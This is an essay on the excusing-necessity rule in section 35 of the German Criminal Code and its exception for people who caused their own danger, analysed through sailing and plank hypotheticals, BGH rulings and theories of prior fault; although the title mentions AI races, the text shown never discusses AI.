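# Self-caused danger and the excuse of necessity in German and other civil-law systems, and what it implies for AI races

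## How German law separates excuse from justification

German criminal law has two rules for people who commit an offence to escape an emergency. Section 34 of the *Criminal Code*, on justifying necessity, makes the act lawful. Under section 35, on excusing necessity, the act stays unlawful, but the person bears no blame and is not punished. Section 35 has an exception for people who could fairly have been required to put up with the danger, and the statute's first example is a person who caused it. The exception is therefore a self-caused danger rule, which is any rule that withholds or weakens a necessity defence because the person pleading it caused the danger.

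Other legal systems have such rules too. German law is a sensible place to start, partly because German criminal theory has influenced the law in many other places. *The Promise of German Criminal Law* (Dubber 2005) lists Spain, Portugal, Austria, Greece, Turkey, Latin America, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among them.

### Three steps in a fixed order

German lawyers analyse every criminal charge in the same three steps. They first consider the offence, which is whether the accused did what the statute describes, such as killing a human being. The second step is unlawfulness. Someone who kills an attacker in self-defence has done what the statute describes, but self-defence is a justification, which makes the act lawful. The third step is blame (*Schuld*, also translated as guilt or culpability), which concerns the person rather than the act. The accused may have an excuse even though the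 act was unlawful.

*Tripartite Structures* (2007) explains that each step creates a presumption about the next. Conduct that fits the definition of an offence is presumed wrongful unless a justification applies, and a person who acts wrongfully is presumed blameworthy unless an excuse applies. A court therefore reaches section 35 only after it has rejected every justification, including section 34.

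*Der verantwortungsausschließende Notstand und verwandte Fälle (Teil 1)* (Hefendehl, 2023), a set of lecture notes from the University of Freiburg, distinguishes excuses, which apply at the third step, from cases in which a precondition of blame is missing altogether. With an excuse, some blame remains, but too little to deserve punishment. On the usual account, the blame is reduced because the act saved something of value, which offsets part of the wrong, and because the person acted under a pressure that makes obeying the law too much to ask. The notes also set out the view of the criminal law scholars Roxin and Greco, who start from the stricter premise that the person could, if necessary, have borne the danger and obeyed. On their view, the state forgoes punishment because situations this exceptional seldom call for it as a means of prevention.

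### Two swimmers and one plank

*Excused Necessity in Western Legal Philosophy* (2015) treats the plank of Carneades, named after an ancient Greek philosopher, as the well-known case in the field. Two shipwrecked people, say Anna and Ben, are about to drown, and there is a plank that will carry only one of them.

In an easier version of the case, Anna is safe in a lifeboat, her trunk is floating on the plank, and Ben tips the trunk into the sea so that he can climb on. He has destroyed her property, but he faced a present danger to his life and had no other way to save himself, and his life substantially outweighs her trunk. Section 34 therefore applies, and Ben has acted lawfully.

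If Anna is on the plank and Ben pushes her off to save himself, and she drowns, section 34 does not justify the killing, because one life does not substantially outweigh another. Germany's highest court for criminal cases, the Bundesgerichtshof, took this position in BGH (2003), an appeal by a woman who had shot her sleeping husband after some fifteen years of violence. The judges said that protecting her own and her daughters' bodily safety could not outweigh his life, and added that the balance would not have favoured killing him even if he had posed an acute threat to the life of someone in the family. Section 35 does not require the rescued interest to be the weightier one, so Ben goes unpunished even though he killed unlawfully.

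The two sections differ in other respects as well:

| | Section 34 (justification) | Section 35 (excuse) |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the act | Lawful | Unlawful, but without blame |
| Must the victim tolerate it? | Yes | No |
| Must the rescued interest substantially outweigh the other? | Yes | No |
| Interests one may rescue | Life, limb, liberty, honour, property or any other legal interest | Life, limb or liberty |
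| People one may rescue | Anyone | Oneself, a relative or another close person |
| Clause on who must bear the danger | None | Yes, in the second sentence |

The choice of section does not change the verdict for Ben, but it does change what Anna may do. Section 32 permits whatever force is necessary against a present unlawful attack. Ben's push is such an attack, so Anna may kick him away, and a stranger in a passing boat may help her. Her kick is lawful, so Ben cannot claim self-defence against it. When Ben goes for the trunk, however, he is acting lawfully, so Anna has no right of self-defence and must let him.

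Kindhäuser's *Notwehr*, a lecture script on self-defence, records a widespread minority view that only a blameworthy attack triggers the right of self-defence, because a blameless attacker does not challenge the authority of the law. On that view, Anna would have to rely on the rules of justifying necessity instead. Most German lawyers reject this view and follow the wording of the statute, under which an unlawful attack is enough. But they too narrow the right against blameless attackers, by asking whether the defence was called for in the circumstances. This limit should make little difference to Anna, whose only alternative is to drown, though it would matter more on dry land, where she could step aside.

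The victim's right to resist is also at issue in a German dispute about threats. Suppose someone threatens to kill Ben unless he kills a neighbour's dog. Some writers would justify Ben under section 34, because he deserves the law's protection as much as a person threatened by a flood. Others would only excuse him, because if he were justified, the neighbour would have to let him kill the dog. They add that a person who gives in to a threat has joined the side of wrong. Hefendehl finds this argument circular, because it assumes that Ben does wrong, which is the point in dispute. A middle position would justify Ben under section 34 for killing the dog, but would only excuse him under section 35 if the threat made him beat the neighbour badly enough to put him in hospital, so that the neighbour could fight back. This position seems the most attractive of the three because it gives weight to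 what the neighbour stands to lose.

Dubber describes how a popular German textbook by Jescheck and Weigend uses the distinction to criticise an English court. In *Dudley and Stephens* (1884), a case of killing and cannibalism after a shipwreck, the judges assumed that necessity could only be a justification, not an excuse. Since it could not justify murder, they sentenced the defendants to death, but a royal pardon cut the sentence to six months. According to the textbook, the correct result was to acquit them on the ground of excuse. Dubber notes that the idea of a single correct solution to a case is foreign to English and American lawyers. Still, the pardon suggests that English law needed to recognise necessity as an excuse.

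### What a person must show under section 35

The first sentence of section 35(1) has several elements, and German courts and writers read most of them narrowly.

The excuse applies only to **a danger to life, limb or liberty**. Limb means bodily integrity, and liberty means freedom to move about, not freedom to decide as one likes. Trivial harms do not count, and neither do threats to property or reputation, however desperate they make the person. A defendant who wrongly believes that a threat to property is enough gains nothing from the mistake, because it concerns the legal limits of the excuse, not the facts.

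There must be **a present danger**, but its source does not matter. *Der rechtfertigende Notstand und verwandte Fälle (Teil 1)*, a companion Freiburg lecture on section 34, includes natural disasters and the turmoil of war. Most writers judge the danger as a sensible observer in the person's position would have judged it before the act. Hefendehl gives "present" the same broad meaning in both sections. The BGH defines danger as a situation in which the facts make harm probable. The danger is present once protective steps must begin immediately to be certain of preventing the harm. This can include a lasting danger, which may lead to injury at any moment but might also not do so for a while. The husband was asleep when his wife shot him, but he had previously attacked her immediately on waking, and the judges thought a present danger likely on these facts.

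**To oneself, a relative or another close person.** The statutory list of relatives includes fiancés, foster children and the spouses of siblings, and a former spouse still counts after a divorce. A "close person" is someone outside that list with whom the actor has a lasting bond of similar strength. By Hefendehl's account, this includes a good friend but not a mere colleague. The excuse is based on the overwhelming pressure the actor feels, and it is limited to these people on the assumption that few would feel the same pressure on behalf of strangers.

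**The danger must not be avertable in any other way.** The act must be capable of removing the danger, and among equally effective means the person must choose the one that does least harm. They don't have to gamble on an uncertain alternative, but they may not simply take the quickest and easiest route. In the woman's case, the trial court had convicted her of murder and sentenced her to nine years without considering section 35, and the BGH set the conviction aside for that reason. But it also told the new trial court that families in her position can normally get effective help from the police, other authorities or a women's shelter, and that it thought it rather unlikely she had no workable alternative. Evidence that the authorities had failed to act on earlier requests could have suggested otherwise. Otto, a commentator whom Hefendehl cites, doubted that state help is as effective as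 the judges supposed.

**An act done to avert the danger.** The person must know of the danger and act to escape it, though they may have other motives as well.

Section 35(2) covers someone who wrongly believes in facts that would satisfy these conditions. The person escapes punishment if the mistake was unavoidable, and the court must reduce the sentence if it was avoidable. This was probably the woman's more promising argument, though the BGH wanted strict scrutiny of how carefully she had looked for other ways out, because she was about to take a life.

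### When a person must bear the danger

Under the second sentence of section 35(1) of the *Criminal Code*, in the official translation, a person loses the excuse only "to the extent that" he or she "could be expected, under the circumstances, to accept the danger". German lawyers call this test *Zumutbarkeit*, or reasonable expectation. The words "in particular because" then introduce two examples, that the offender caused the danger or stood in a special legal relationship. Causing the danger therefore does not automatically remove the excuse. Kunovic, Wache and Degen (2025), in *Übersicht*, a Freiburg teaching outline, describe the sentence as two standard examples plus a general clause.

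Causing the danger does not by itself rule out the excuse, because the court must still decide whether this person could fairly be expected to bear this danger. Some people must also bear a danger they did not cause. The short version leaves out both points. The words "to the extent that" also allow the duty to bear danger to be limited, so someone might have to accept a beating but not death.

The two readings lead to different results in the case of the woman who shot her husband. She had left him for a women's shelter in 1988, but she went back after four weeks, when he promised to reform, and stayed for another thirteen years. In an everyday sense, her return helped to cause the later danger. But the BGH held that staying with a violent husband does not count as causing the danger within the meaning of section 35. German writers agree that causation alone is not enough to lose the excuse,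 but they disagree about what else is required. Hefendehl's standard example of someone who does lose it is a person who carelessly sets out on a dangerous sailing trip without a life jacket, capsizes, and tears the jacket off a companion.

A special legal relationship is a duty towards the public that usually comes with a job. Soldiers, police officers, firefighters and judges can have one. A firefighter who refuses a call-out for fear of smoke cannot readily be excused, because she chose the job knowing what sort of danger it involved, and other people rely on her. The duty covers only risks typical of the role. A doctor must accept some risk of infection. A mountain guide must accept the ordinary dangers of mountains, but not the extra danger created by clients who break agreed rules or have lied about their experience. Marriage did not create such a duty for the woman in the 2003 case,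 given how serious and prolonged the violence was.

Even a firefighter need not accept certain or highly probable death. Hefendehl's wording suggests that this limit protects everyone, which is hard to reconcile with the case of the sailor, who may well drown without the companion's jacket. Perhaps the limit applies only to occupational duties, where the firefighter example appears, and someone who created the emergency can be required to accept more danger than someone whose job is to face it.

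The general clause covers cases outside the two examples. A parent's duty to protect a child creates no special legal relationship, because it is owed to one person and not to the public, but the parent may still have to accept more danger than a stranger would. People must also tolerate lawful self-defence, so Ben cannot treat Anna's kicks as a new danger that excuses him.

Proportion also matters under section 35. A person who blinds a bystander to avoid a broken wrist should have accepted the broken wrist. But the threshold differs from that of section 34, which justifies an act only if the interest saved substantially outweighs the one sacrificed. Under section 35, disproportion defeats the excuse only if the victim's loss substantially outweighs what the person saved. Taking one life to save another therefore fails the test for justification, but it is not too disproportionate to be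 excused.

If the excuse fails, the court may still reduce the punishment, unless the duty to bear the danger came from a special legal relationship.

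## What counts as having caused the danger

### From "without fault" to "caused"

Section 54 of the *Criminal Code* contained the excuse until 1 January 1975 and required the emergency to be *unverschuldet*, meaning that it arose without fault. Section 35, which replaced it, uses the word "caused" instead.

Taken literally, the new word covers many more people. Suppose Eva is out hiking, takes the left-hand path at a fork and runs into a landslide. She saves herself by shoving a stranger out of the only sheltered spot, and the rocks break his legs. She would have been safe on the right-hand path, so her choice was one of the causes of her danger, though nobody would call it a fault. She would still have been excused under section 54. Under section 35, on a literal reading, she caused the danger and may have had to bear it.

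The reform also changed the law for people who act under threats, which the code of 1871 had covered separately in section 52. Filgut's *Der Nötigungsnotstand als Rechtfertigungsgrund* quotes the old provision, which spared anyone who acted under irresistible force, or under a threat of present danger to their own or a relative's life or limb that they could not otherwise avert. On this wording, it did not matter why the person had been threatened. A man whose creditors threatened to kill him could plead section 52 even if he had been reckless to borrow from them. The reformers dropped the section, and German lawyers now judge coerced acts under the general rules in sections 34 and 35. The exception for people who caused the danger therefore applies to threats too.

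A special committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, prepared the reform from two rival drafts. The government had published one in 1962, and a group of law professors had written the other, known as the Alternative Draft. *Entwurf eines Strafgesetzbuches (Allgemeiner Teil)*, by Diemer-Nicolaus, Busse and Dorn, put the Alternative Draft's text before parliament for the liberal party FDP. The excuse in this draft has no clause on self-caused danger. A person who commits an unlawful act to avert a present danger acts without guilt if, in the circumstances of the act, one could not expect them to behave differently. If one could, the court may reduce the sentence. A judge who thought the defendant had been foolish to get into danger would have had to consider this under the general question of what one could expect. The defendant might have replied that the circumstances of the act do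 not include how they got into danger.

Both drafts used reasonable expectation to restrict the excuse, and legal scholars feared that judges would take this as permission to restrict it further than case law and scholarship had. The Bundestag committee therefore moved reasonable expectation from the main rule to a second sentence, to make clear that it was an exception. It added self-caused danger and special legal relationships as examples to guide judges, who were to make a person bear the danger only for reasons of similar weight.

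The committee made two brief remarks about self-caused danger. The first was that only the conduct of the person pleading the excuse counts. This matters when someone acts to rescue a relative, and the old wording had left it open because "without fault" described the emergency, not a person. The second was that causing the danger can rule out the excuse even when the person was not culpable. The committee did not explain when this would be so, but it evidently chose the new word on purpose and meant the exception to reach some people who were not to blame for their danger.

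The committee did not say why it widened the exception in a reform that was meant to protect the excuse from judges, but it may have been readier to do so because it had softened the consequences. Section 54 made the absence of fault a condition of the defence, whereas under section 35 having caused the danger is only a reason for concluding that the person should have borne it, and a court that reaches this conclusion can still reduce the sentence. The committee argued that the pressure on such a person can be about as great as in a true case of necessity. It also complained that the 1962 draft forced judges to choose between letting the person off and sentencing from the ordinary range, which could be unfair for the gravest crimes.

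### How much fault the word requires

On the broadest reading, a person has caused a danger if it would not have arisen without something they did. This fits the text, and nothing in the committee's remarks excludes it. But German writers reject it because, as Hefendehl explains, causation by itself is neutral as to blame. On this reading, Eva caused her danger, and so did a man who rents a flat with a faulty boiler and a woman who accepts a lift from a driver who then has a stroke. Few people face an emergency without having gone somewhere or done something first, so the exception would cover nearly everyone. The reading also fits poorly with the committee's plan. The committee meant self-caused danger to show judges how weighty a reason must be before a person has to bear the danger, and the choice of a path at a fork has no weight.

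A defender of the literal reading could fairly answer that the court must still ask whether Eva could reasonably be expected to bear the landslide, and would surely conclude that she could not. But then the word "caused" would hardly affect the decision, and the judge would have to look for fault anyway when deciding what could reasonably be expected of her.

One of the two readings in the outline by Kunovic and colleagues requires that the person created the conflict intentionally or negligently. This reading is attractive because intention and negligence are the ordinary concepts of criminal fault, which judges apply every day. The *Criminal Code* does not define them, but the bill tabled by Diemer-Nicolaus and colleagues does. Under that bill, people act intentionally if they know what they are doing and want it, or if they seriously think a result is possible and accept it. They act negligently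 if they fail to take the care they are obliged and able to take.

However, lawyers normally use these concepts to ask whether someone intentionally or negligently brought about a result that the law forbids, such as a death. The law does not forbid getting into danger, and someone who endangers only themselves breaches no duty of care to anyone else. This may be why the formula refers to creating "the conflict" rather than the danger, since a conflict involves a second person, to whom one can owe a duty.

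The other reading in the outline is that a person has caused the danger if they entered, without sufficient reason, a situation that could foreseeably lead to an emergency. Kunovic and colleagues equate this with conduct that objectively breaches a duty. "Objectively" means that the court compares the conduct with what a sensible person would have done, regardless of what this particular defendant was able to understand.

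The two phrases do not cover quite the same cases. A father who drives through a red light to get a bleeding child to hospital breaks a rule for an excellent reason. Someone who climbs a cliff in sandals runs a pointless risk that no rule forbids. The phrases match only if the duty is a very general duty not to run a foreseeable risk of an emergency without good reason.

The obvious worry about sufficient reason is that it is vague. Judges would have to decide whether a mountain view is a good enough reason to go up a mountain. If pleasure never counted, every skier and diver would be at risk of losing the excuse, and if it always counted, hardly anyone would lose it. The test is easier to apply if the court asks whether there was sufficient reason for the specific thing that made the activity so dangerous. Sailing for pleasure is acceptable, but most people would agree that there is seldom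 any reason to sail without a life jacket.

According to Hefendehl, the prevailing view is that the person must have caused the danger in a blameworthy way (*vorwerfbar*), for example by getting into it needlessly. If *vorwerfbar* has its usual meaning in German criminal law, the court must ask whether this defendant, with their own knowledge and abilities, could have been expected to stay out of danger. Someone too inexperienced to see the risk would keep the excuse, even if a sensible person would have seen it. Section 35 is about whether a person can be blamed, so it seems odd to deny them the excuse because of earlier conduct for which they can't be blamed.

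The personal reading counts only culpable causing, which conflicts with the committee's remark that other kinds count too. A supporter could reply that the remark is half a sentence long, that it comes from the committee's report and not from the statute, and that judges should follow the purpose of the excuse. The two camps may also be closer than their labels suggest. For further reading on blameworthy causing, Hefendehl refers students to an overview of dangers that someone caused "objectively in breach of duty", which is the rival view's wording.

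### What the person must have been able to foresee

Every reading except bare causation depends on what the person should have foreseen. This might be only that they could end up in danger, or also that they might have to harm someone else to get out of it.

Hefendehl requires that the person could have foreseen both the predicament and the need to encroach on other people's interests. The requirement that someone created "the conflict" intentionally or negligently also suggests that both must be foreseeable. The formula about sufficient reason seems to require less, only that the danger could foreseeably lead to a *Notstandslage*, an emergency situation. The outline by Kunovic and colleagues uses this term for the present danger to life, limb or liberty, and puts the harmful act under a separate heading. The wording of a two-page outline is limited evidence for this reading, but whether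 the need to harm others must also be foreseeable could decide a case.

Suppose Max goes sailing alone without a life jacket and capsizes. In the water he meets a stranger from another wreck and tears off her life jacket. He could easily have foreseen that he might drown, but hardly that a stranger with a life jacket would drift past. On Hefendehl's test, he has not caused the danger in the relevant sense and keeps the excuse. If it is enough that he could have foreseen the danger, he may lose the excuse.

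Hefendehl's answer has some merit. When Max set out alone, he was risking his own life, which the law allows him to do. His carelessness concerns other people only if he should have realised that they might suffer for it. But the result is hard to accept from the stranger's point of view. She had even less to do with Max's trip than a companion would have had, yet a companion would be better protected, because Max could have foreseen taking a jacket from someone sitting next to him.

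Much depends on how precisely we describe what Max had to foresee. He could have predicted that a drowning man will grab whatever keeps him afloat, whoever it belongs to, though he could not have predicted this particular swimmer or jacket. If this general foresight is enough, the two tests will rarely give different answers. Negligence law usually uses descriptions about this broad, and it would be reasonable to do the same here.

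### The sailing case and its variations

In the textbook case that Hefendehl uses, Max sets out with Lena on a dangerous sailing trip and does not bring a life jacket. The boat capsizes and Max tears Lena's jacket off her. He caused the danger under every reading, because he was careless, had no reason to leave his jacket behind, and could have foreseen this conflict with two people and one jacket on board.

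Small changes to the facts separate the readings.

Suppose the forecast is good and Max is wearing a sound life jacket, but a freak squall overturns the boat and rips the jacket off him. He caused his danger only in the sense in which Eva caused hers, and everyone who rejects bare causation would still excuse him. It would be different if Max had left his jacket at home. Sailors wear life jackets because the weather can surprise them, so he could have foreseen that the boat might capsize, even if he could not have foreseen that particular squall.

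Now suppose that Max and Lena hear a distress call from a family in a sinking boat. Lena puts on the only jacket on the jetty, and they set out at once, although both know that they might capsize. Max has an excellent reason for entering the danger, so he has not caused it on the reading that turns on sufficient reason, and nobody would blame him personally. That result is harder to reach on the reading based on intention or negligence, because he seriously thought it possible that two people would end up in the water with one jacket between them, and he accepted that possibility. Under the definition in the bill of Diemer-Nicolaus and colleagues, this amounts to creating the conflict intentionally. One could repair the reading by adding that creating the conflict must also have been wrong, but then the court has to decide whether Max had a good reason to go, which is already the test under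 the rival reading.

Suppose Lena sees that Max has no jacket, tells him so, and comes along anyway. Her knowledge does not change whether Max caused the danger on any of the readings, because they all concern his conduct. It could still matter when the court considers what it was fair to expect of him "under the circumstances", since he might argue that she chose to share the risk. That argument seems weak, because Lena accepted only the risk of sailing with a man who might drown. She wore her own jacket to avoid drowning herself, and she did not agree to give it up. Max would have a much better case if she had owned the boat and wrongly assured him that there was a second jacket in the locker. He could then say that he had taken reasonable care, and only bare causation would count against him.

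Finally, Max might be a beginner on holiday who hired the boat from someone who never mentioned life jackets. A sensible sailor would have asked for one, so Max caused the danger under an objective standard, but he may not have if the court must be able to blame him personally. A negligence standard gives the same answer as personal blame here if it depends on what Max was capable of.

| Version | Bare causation | Intention or negligence | No sufficient reason | Personal blame |
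|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless trip without a jacket | Caused | Caused | Caused | Caused |
| Freak squall rips off Max's jacket | Caused | Not caused | Not caused | Not caused |
| Rescue trip with one jacket | Caused | Caused, if he accepted the possible conflict | Not caused | Not caused |
| Lena knew that Max had no jacket | Caused | Caused | Caused | Caused |
| Max is a beginner | Caused | Not caused, if his own abilities matter | Caused | Possibly not caused |
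| Max sails alone and robs a stranger | Caused | Not caused, on a narrow view of foresight | Caused, if foreseeing the danger is enough | Not caused, on a narrow view of foresight |

The reading based on sufficient reason seems the best of the four. It spares the rescuer without needing any modification, and it is consistent with the committee's decision to cover more than culpable causing. Its result for the beginner is harsh, but the statute allows a court to find that he caused the danger and still conclude that, given his inexperience, he could not be expected to bear it.

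### The woman who stayed with a violent husband

The BGH had an opportunity to choose between these readings in its judgment of 25 March 2003, on the woman who shot her sleeping husband. If bare causation were enough, it would have been easy to argue that she had caused the danger herself. He belonged to a biker gang and began slapping her soon after they met in 1983, but she married him three years later. After their first daughter was born, he also punched and kicked her, including while she was pregnant with the second. In 1988 she returned to him from a women's shelter. In 1993 he kicked her so hard with combat boots that he bruised her kidney, and she told the hospital that she had fallen. She could have acted differently at each of these points, and the danger of September 2001 might never have arisen.

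She also had reasons for what she did. Her parents would not take her in because they feared he would come after her. After she returned from the shelter, he repeatedly threatened to harm their daughters if she left again, and told her that he could find her anywhere and could have his friends attack her even if he was in prison. The trial court knew these gangs to be extremely violent. In the months before the shooting he became more brutal and began to hit the daughters too. On the last night he shouted at her, spat on her and hit her in the face for half an hour before going to bed. Later that morning she found his revolver while tidying up. She hesitated for some time, then went into the bedroom and fired all eight rounds from about 60 centimetres, hitting him twice.

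The judges held in two sentences that neither her staying nor the marriage ruled out the excuse. They cited no authority on either point, though they cited several earlier rulings on what a danger is and when it is present. They also did not say what would count as causing the danger. Karsten Gaede, who edited the judgment for a legal database, was a little more cautious in a headnote, writing that staying is not enough on its own.

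The ruling shows that neither bare causation nor foresight is enough to count as having caused the danger. By 2001 the next beating was close to certain, as the judges observed when they considered whether there was a danger. If a person caused every danger they knowingly entered, she would have caused this one. Some other element must have been missing, and each of the narrower readings suggests a different one. She did not neglect any care she owed her husband, she had serious reasons for staying, and she could not be blamed for staying.

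Another possible explanation, which none of the usual readings mentions, is that the immediate source of the danger was her husband's own crime. On this view, when a person freely chooses to attack someone, the attacker, not the victim, has caused the danger, whatever the victim did beforehand. That would be a sensible rule for violent marriages, but it would be too broad as a general rule, because it would also protect people who go into business with violent criminals and then receive threats from them.

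The ruling on causing the danger was of limited help to the woman, because the judges still expected her to have sought outside help. They added that courts should not set the bar too high for finding that there was another way out, particularly when the defendant has taken a life. The judges therefore did not hold her years of staying against her, but they did take into account that she could probably have left that morning.

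The distinction affects the punishment as well as the verdict. The second sentence of section 35(1) allows the court to reduce the punishment of someone who should have borne a danger they caused. That power is not available if the danger was avertable in another way, because the excuse then fails under the first sentence. The defendant must instead rely on the separate rule about mistakes, as the woman did, or on other grounds for leniency. A defendant who caused the danger may therefore be better off if the court rejects the excuse for that reason than if it finds that they could have called the police.

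### What courts decide on instead

Drug dealers who are threatened by other dealers have usually broken the law to get into that position, so their cases are a natural place to look for rulings on self-caused danger. In BGH (2002), two middlemen had arranged the sale of 35 kilograms of hashish for 87,000 marks, but the supplier delivered four kilograms of hashish and 31 kilograms of chocolate. One of the buyers blamed the middlemen and threatened to kill them unless they returned the money within 48 hours. They drove to the supplier's home town with a friend but could not get hold of him, so the friend and one of the middlemen used an unloaded blank-firing pistol to abduct the supplier's girlfriend from her flat. The other middleman guarded her in the car. The supplier then had 77,000 marks handed over.

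The judges set aside the convictions for kidnapping with a view to extortion for a reason unconnected with necessity. The buyers had a legal right to get their money back from a supplier who had cheated them, and the trial court had not properly established that the defendants meant to obtain money unlawfully. But the judges thought the facts pointed to the equally serious crime of hostage-taking, so they gave the new trial court guidance on section 35. Even if the middlemen's lives had been in danger, they could have averted the danger without abducting a woman who had nothing to do with the deal, and the excuse failed "for this reason alone". In particular, they could be expected to go to the police.

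The BGH therefore did not need to decide whether the two men had caused the danger by brokering the sale. On most of the readings they probably had, because they took part in a serious crime without good reason, and it was foreseeable that a cheated drug buyer might turn violent. It is less clear whether they could also have foreseen having to harm an outsider. That again depends on how broadly we describe what they had to foresee. They could not have known about the chocolate or the girlfriend, but they could have known that a failed deal might leave them having to find a large sum of money quickly.

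The judges used the language of the exception in the second sentence, "could be expected", to decide whether the danger was avertable under the first. The two men had just brokered 35 kilograms of hashish, which would have made it hard for them to go to the police. The judges did not discuss this difficulty, and evidently thought the men could still be expected to seek police help. In this way, a court can refuse to let people benefit from their earlier wrongdoing without ruling on what "caused" means.

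Other cases end even earlier, because the court does not believe there was a threat. In BGH (2016), customs officers had found 981 grams of a heroin mixture on a man travelling by train from Brussels to Frankfurt. He had told an investigating judge that some people had asked him to carry the bag and had threatened him in Antwerp with death. At his trial he said he had not known what was in it. The trial court believed only the core of his earlier account, that he had carried the bag for others, and sentenced him to three years. It added that if threats had made him carry the bag, he must have expected it to contain drugs. The BGH treated this as a hypothetical remark about his credibility and saw no reason to examine section 35. In the hashish case, too, the judges had reminded the trial court that it need not accept a defendant's story merely because nobody can disprove it.

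Courts sometimes grant the excuse to people who acted under threats. *Garant(iert) entschuldigt?* (2024), a case note, concerns a man who had pressed another man to the floor in a kitchen. The regional court excused him under section 35 and acquitted him of aiding an attempted murder, but convicted him of failing to help the victim afterwards. Federal prosecutors appealed. The note discusses whether a threat can ever justify an act or only excuse it, and whether the man's earlier conduct gave him a special duty to save the victim, but not how he came to be under threat.

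These are only a few decisions, but judges would seldom rely on the clause because they consider it last, after finding a real danger that the defendant could not have averted in any other way. Police help is usually available in Germany, and few defendants can show that it would have been useless. The sailing case remains the standard example partly because such help is unavailable in the middle of a lake.

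## Why earlier fault weakens an excuse, and by how much

Max is about to drown, and only Lena's life jacket can keep him afloat. His fear does not depend on whether he left his own jacket at home or a squall tore it off. The Bundestag committee accepted that the pressure can be about as great in both cases. Yet if he takes Lena's jacket and she drowns, a German court would excuse him if a squall tore off his own, but may convict him of an intentional killing if he left it at home.

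German writers call such a mistake *Vorverschulden*, or prior fault. Neumann (1985), in *Zurechnung und "Vorverschulden"*, compares several rules that depend on it. Someone who kills in a rage after provocation gets the lower sentence in section 213 only if they were not at fault for the provocation. Similar questions arise when people provoke an attack and then plead self-defence, or get drunk before committing a crime. Neumann observes that a statute like section 35 settles the result without explaining it, and that anyone looking for the reason faces the same difficulties as in cases the code leaves open.

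Whether prior fault should count depends on why the law excuses anyone in an emergency. Leite (2019), in *Notstand und Strafe*, expects a theory of the excuse to explain the detailed structure of section 35, including its exceptions, and to give reasons that one could offer to a punished offender or to the victim of an unpunished one. These are useful tests for the main German theories.

### The pressure of the moment

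The simplest theory is that people in mortal danger are under so much pressure that it would be unfair to require them to obey the law. This explains why the excuse covers threats to life but not to property. It does not explain the exception for self-caused danger, because Max is under the same pressure whether carelessness or bad luck put him in danger.

The theory also has trouble explaining why people who stay calm are excused. Leite points out that a father who kills an uninvolved person to save his son is in principle excused even if he acts in cold blood. Frister, a criminal law scholar whom Leite cites, thinks this is why the excuse needs explaining. If it covered only people overwhelmed by emotion, it would add little to sections 20 and 21, which already deal with severe disturbances of the mind. So the law at most presumes the pressure, without checking for it.

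A supporter could reply that section 35 asks what one can reasonably expect of a person, and that we can expect more of someone who was careless. But the German verb behind this test, *zumuten*, is ambiguous. *Zu den erhöht Gefahrtragungspflichtigen im differenzierten Notstand* (Lugert 1991) discusses two meanings: being entitled to demand something of a person, and believing the person capable of it. Leaving a jacket at home does not make Max any more capable of letting himself drown. We may still be entitled to demand it of him, but that entitlement would have to come from something other than the pressure he felt.

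Section 35 gives Max no right to take the jacket and only spares him punishment. This makes the exception for self-caused danger easier to defend, because it is easier to justify attaching conditions to a waiver of punishment than to a right. Thomas Hobbes's view would support a more radical defence of the drowning man. He held that nobody can give up the right to save himself from death. If that were true, Max could not lose the right through carelessness, and the exception would be indefensible.

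### Less wrong and less blame

On the usual German account, the value of what the person saved offsets part of the wrong, and the pressure reduces the blame. Hefendehl adds that the conduct itself is less bad because its purpose was rescue, and that the person did not act out of hostility to the law.

All of this is still true of the careless Max. His life is worth no less because he forgot his jacket, and he took Lena's to survive. The account therefore needs something to offset these reductions. Neumann describes an idea that would offset them, the "compensation model", in which the emergency reduces the wrong or the blame, and the wrong or blame of the earlier conduct cancels the reduction.

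Suppose, using invented numbers, that killing Lena in ordinary circumstances deserves 10 units of blame, that the emergency takes off 8, and that the state does not punish anyone for the remaining 2. If forgetting the jacket deserves 1 unit, Max ends up with 3, which may be enough to punish him but is far from 10. To get back to 10, his carelessness would have to deserve 8 units, almost as much as the killing. Compensation can therefore explain why Max loses a complete excuse, but it seldom explains why he should receive the full punishment for killing.

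The model also adds the two kinds of blame together. Neumann thinks the usual principles of blame don't allow simply adding in something that happened before the offence. Leaving a jacket at home was careless mainly towards Max himself, and it is not obvious that this can make the later killing of Lena any worse.

### When punishment would prevent nothing

Roxin holds that some blame always remains in an emergency, but that the state forgoes punishment because prevention seldom requires it. In the version from Roxin and Greco's textbook, as Hefendehl reports it, prevention does require punishment in the special cases covered by the second sentence of section 35(1). That version therefore explains the exception without an additional principle.

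The theory still has to explain why prevention requires punishing Max. The prospect of prison is unlikely to influence a man who thinks he will drown within a minute, however he got into the water. It might have influenced him on the jetty, where he was calm and could easily have packed a life jacket. But few sailors know about section 35, and the risk of drowning already gives those who do a much stronger reason to bring one. The argument is stronger for people who run a risk for profit and expect others to suffer the consequences if it goes wrong, such as the middlemen in the hashish case. They can plan ahead and might take the chance of a lenient sentence into account.

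Prevention may also mean keeping the public's trust that the ban on killing is serious. People may well accept that a shipwrecked stranger goes free, but be angry if the man who caused the danger does. We would still need to know whether their anger is justified. Neumann argues that rules of just attribution must limit preventive reasoning. Because the existing theories treat the excuse as a concession by the general public, Leite suspects that they amount to using people as instruments.

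Roxin can answer part of this complaint. On his theory, considerations of prevention can spare a blameworthy person from punishment but never justify punishing someone who is blameless. Max is to blame, because he did wrong and could have done otherwise. But the theory leaves unclear how severely to punish him, since the punishment needed to reassure the public may have little to do with how careless he was.

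### Emergencies that are no accident

Other writers focus on who must answer for the emergency. Günther Jakobs, a German criminal law theorist, treats blame as something society assigns to maintain confidence in its rules. If people can attribute a killing to bad luck or someone else's conduct, they can keep trusting the rule against killing without blaming the killer, but not if the killer caused the emergency. Lugert's account of the excuse combines the pressure theory with Jakobs's thesis, which Lugert calls *fehlende Zufälligkeit* (the emergency was no accident).

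This explanation fits the cases well. The squall and the landslide that hit Eva after she took the left-hand path were both accidents. The woman who stayed with her violent husband could foresee the next beating, but people can attribute that danger to him. A firefighter does not meet a fire by accident, because going to fires is her job. The explanation therefore covers both of the statute's examples, which no theory based on pressure alone can do.

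The account comes close to repeating the rule. Max must bear the danger because it was no accident, and it was no accident because he caused it. Jakobs would add that society needs somebody to blame, but society can blame the wrong person. Stübinger, in *Nicht ohne meine »Schuld«!*, criticises Jakobs's attempt to rebuild the concept of guilt with systems theory, a sociological approach to how societies organise themselves. Stübinger remarks that people find it easy to put guilt on God, the devil, fate or their neighbour, and much harder to explain what guilt is. The ease of shifting guilt seems a good reason not to let public blame alone decide who goes to prison.

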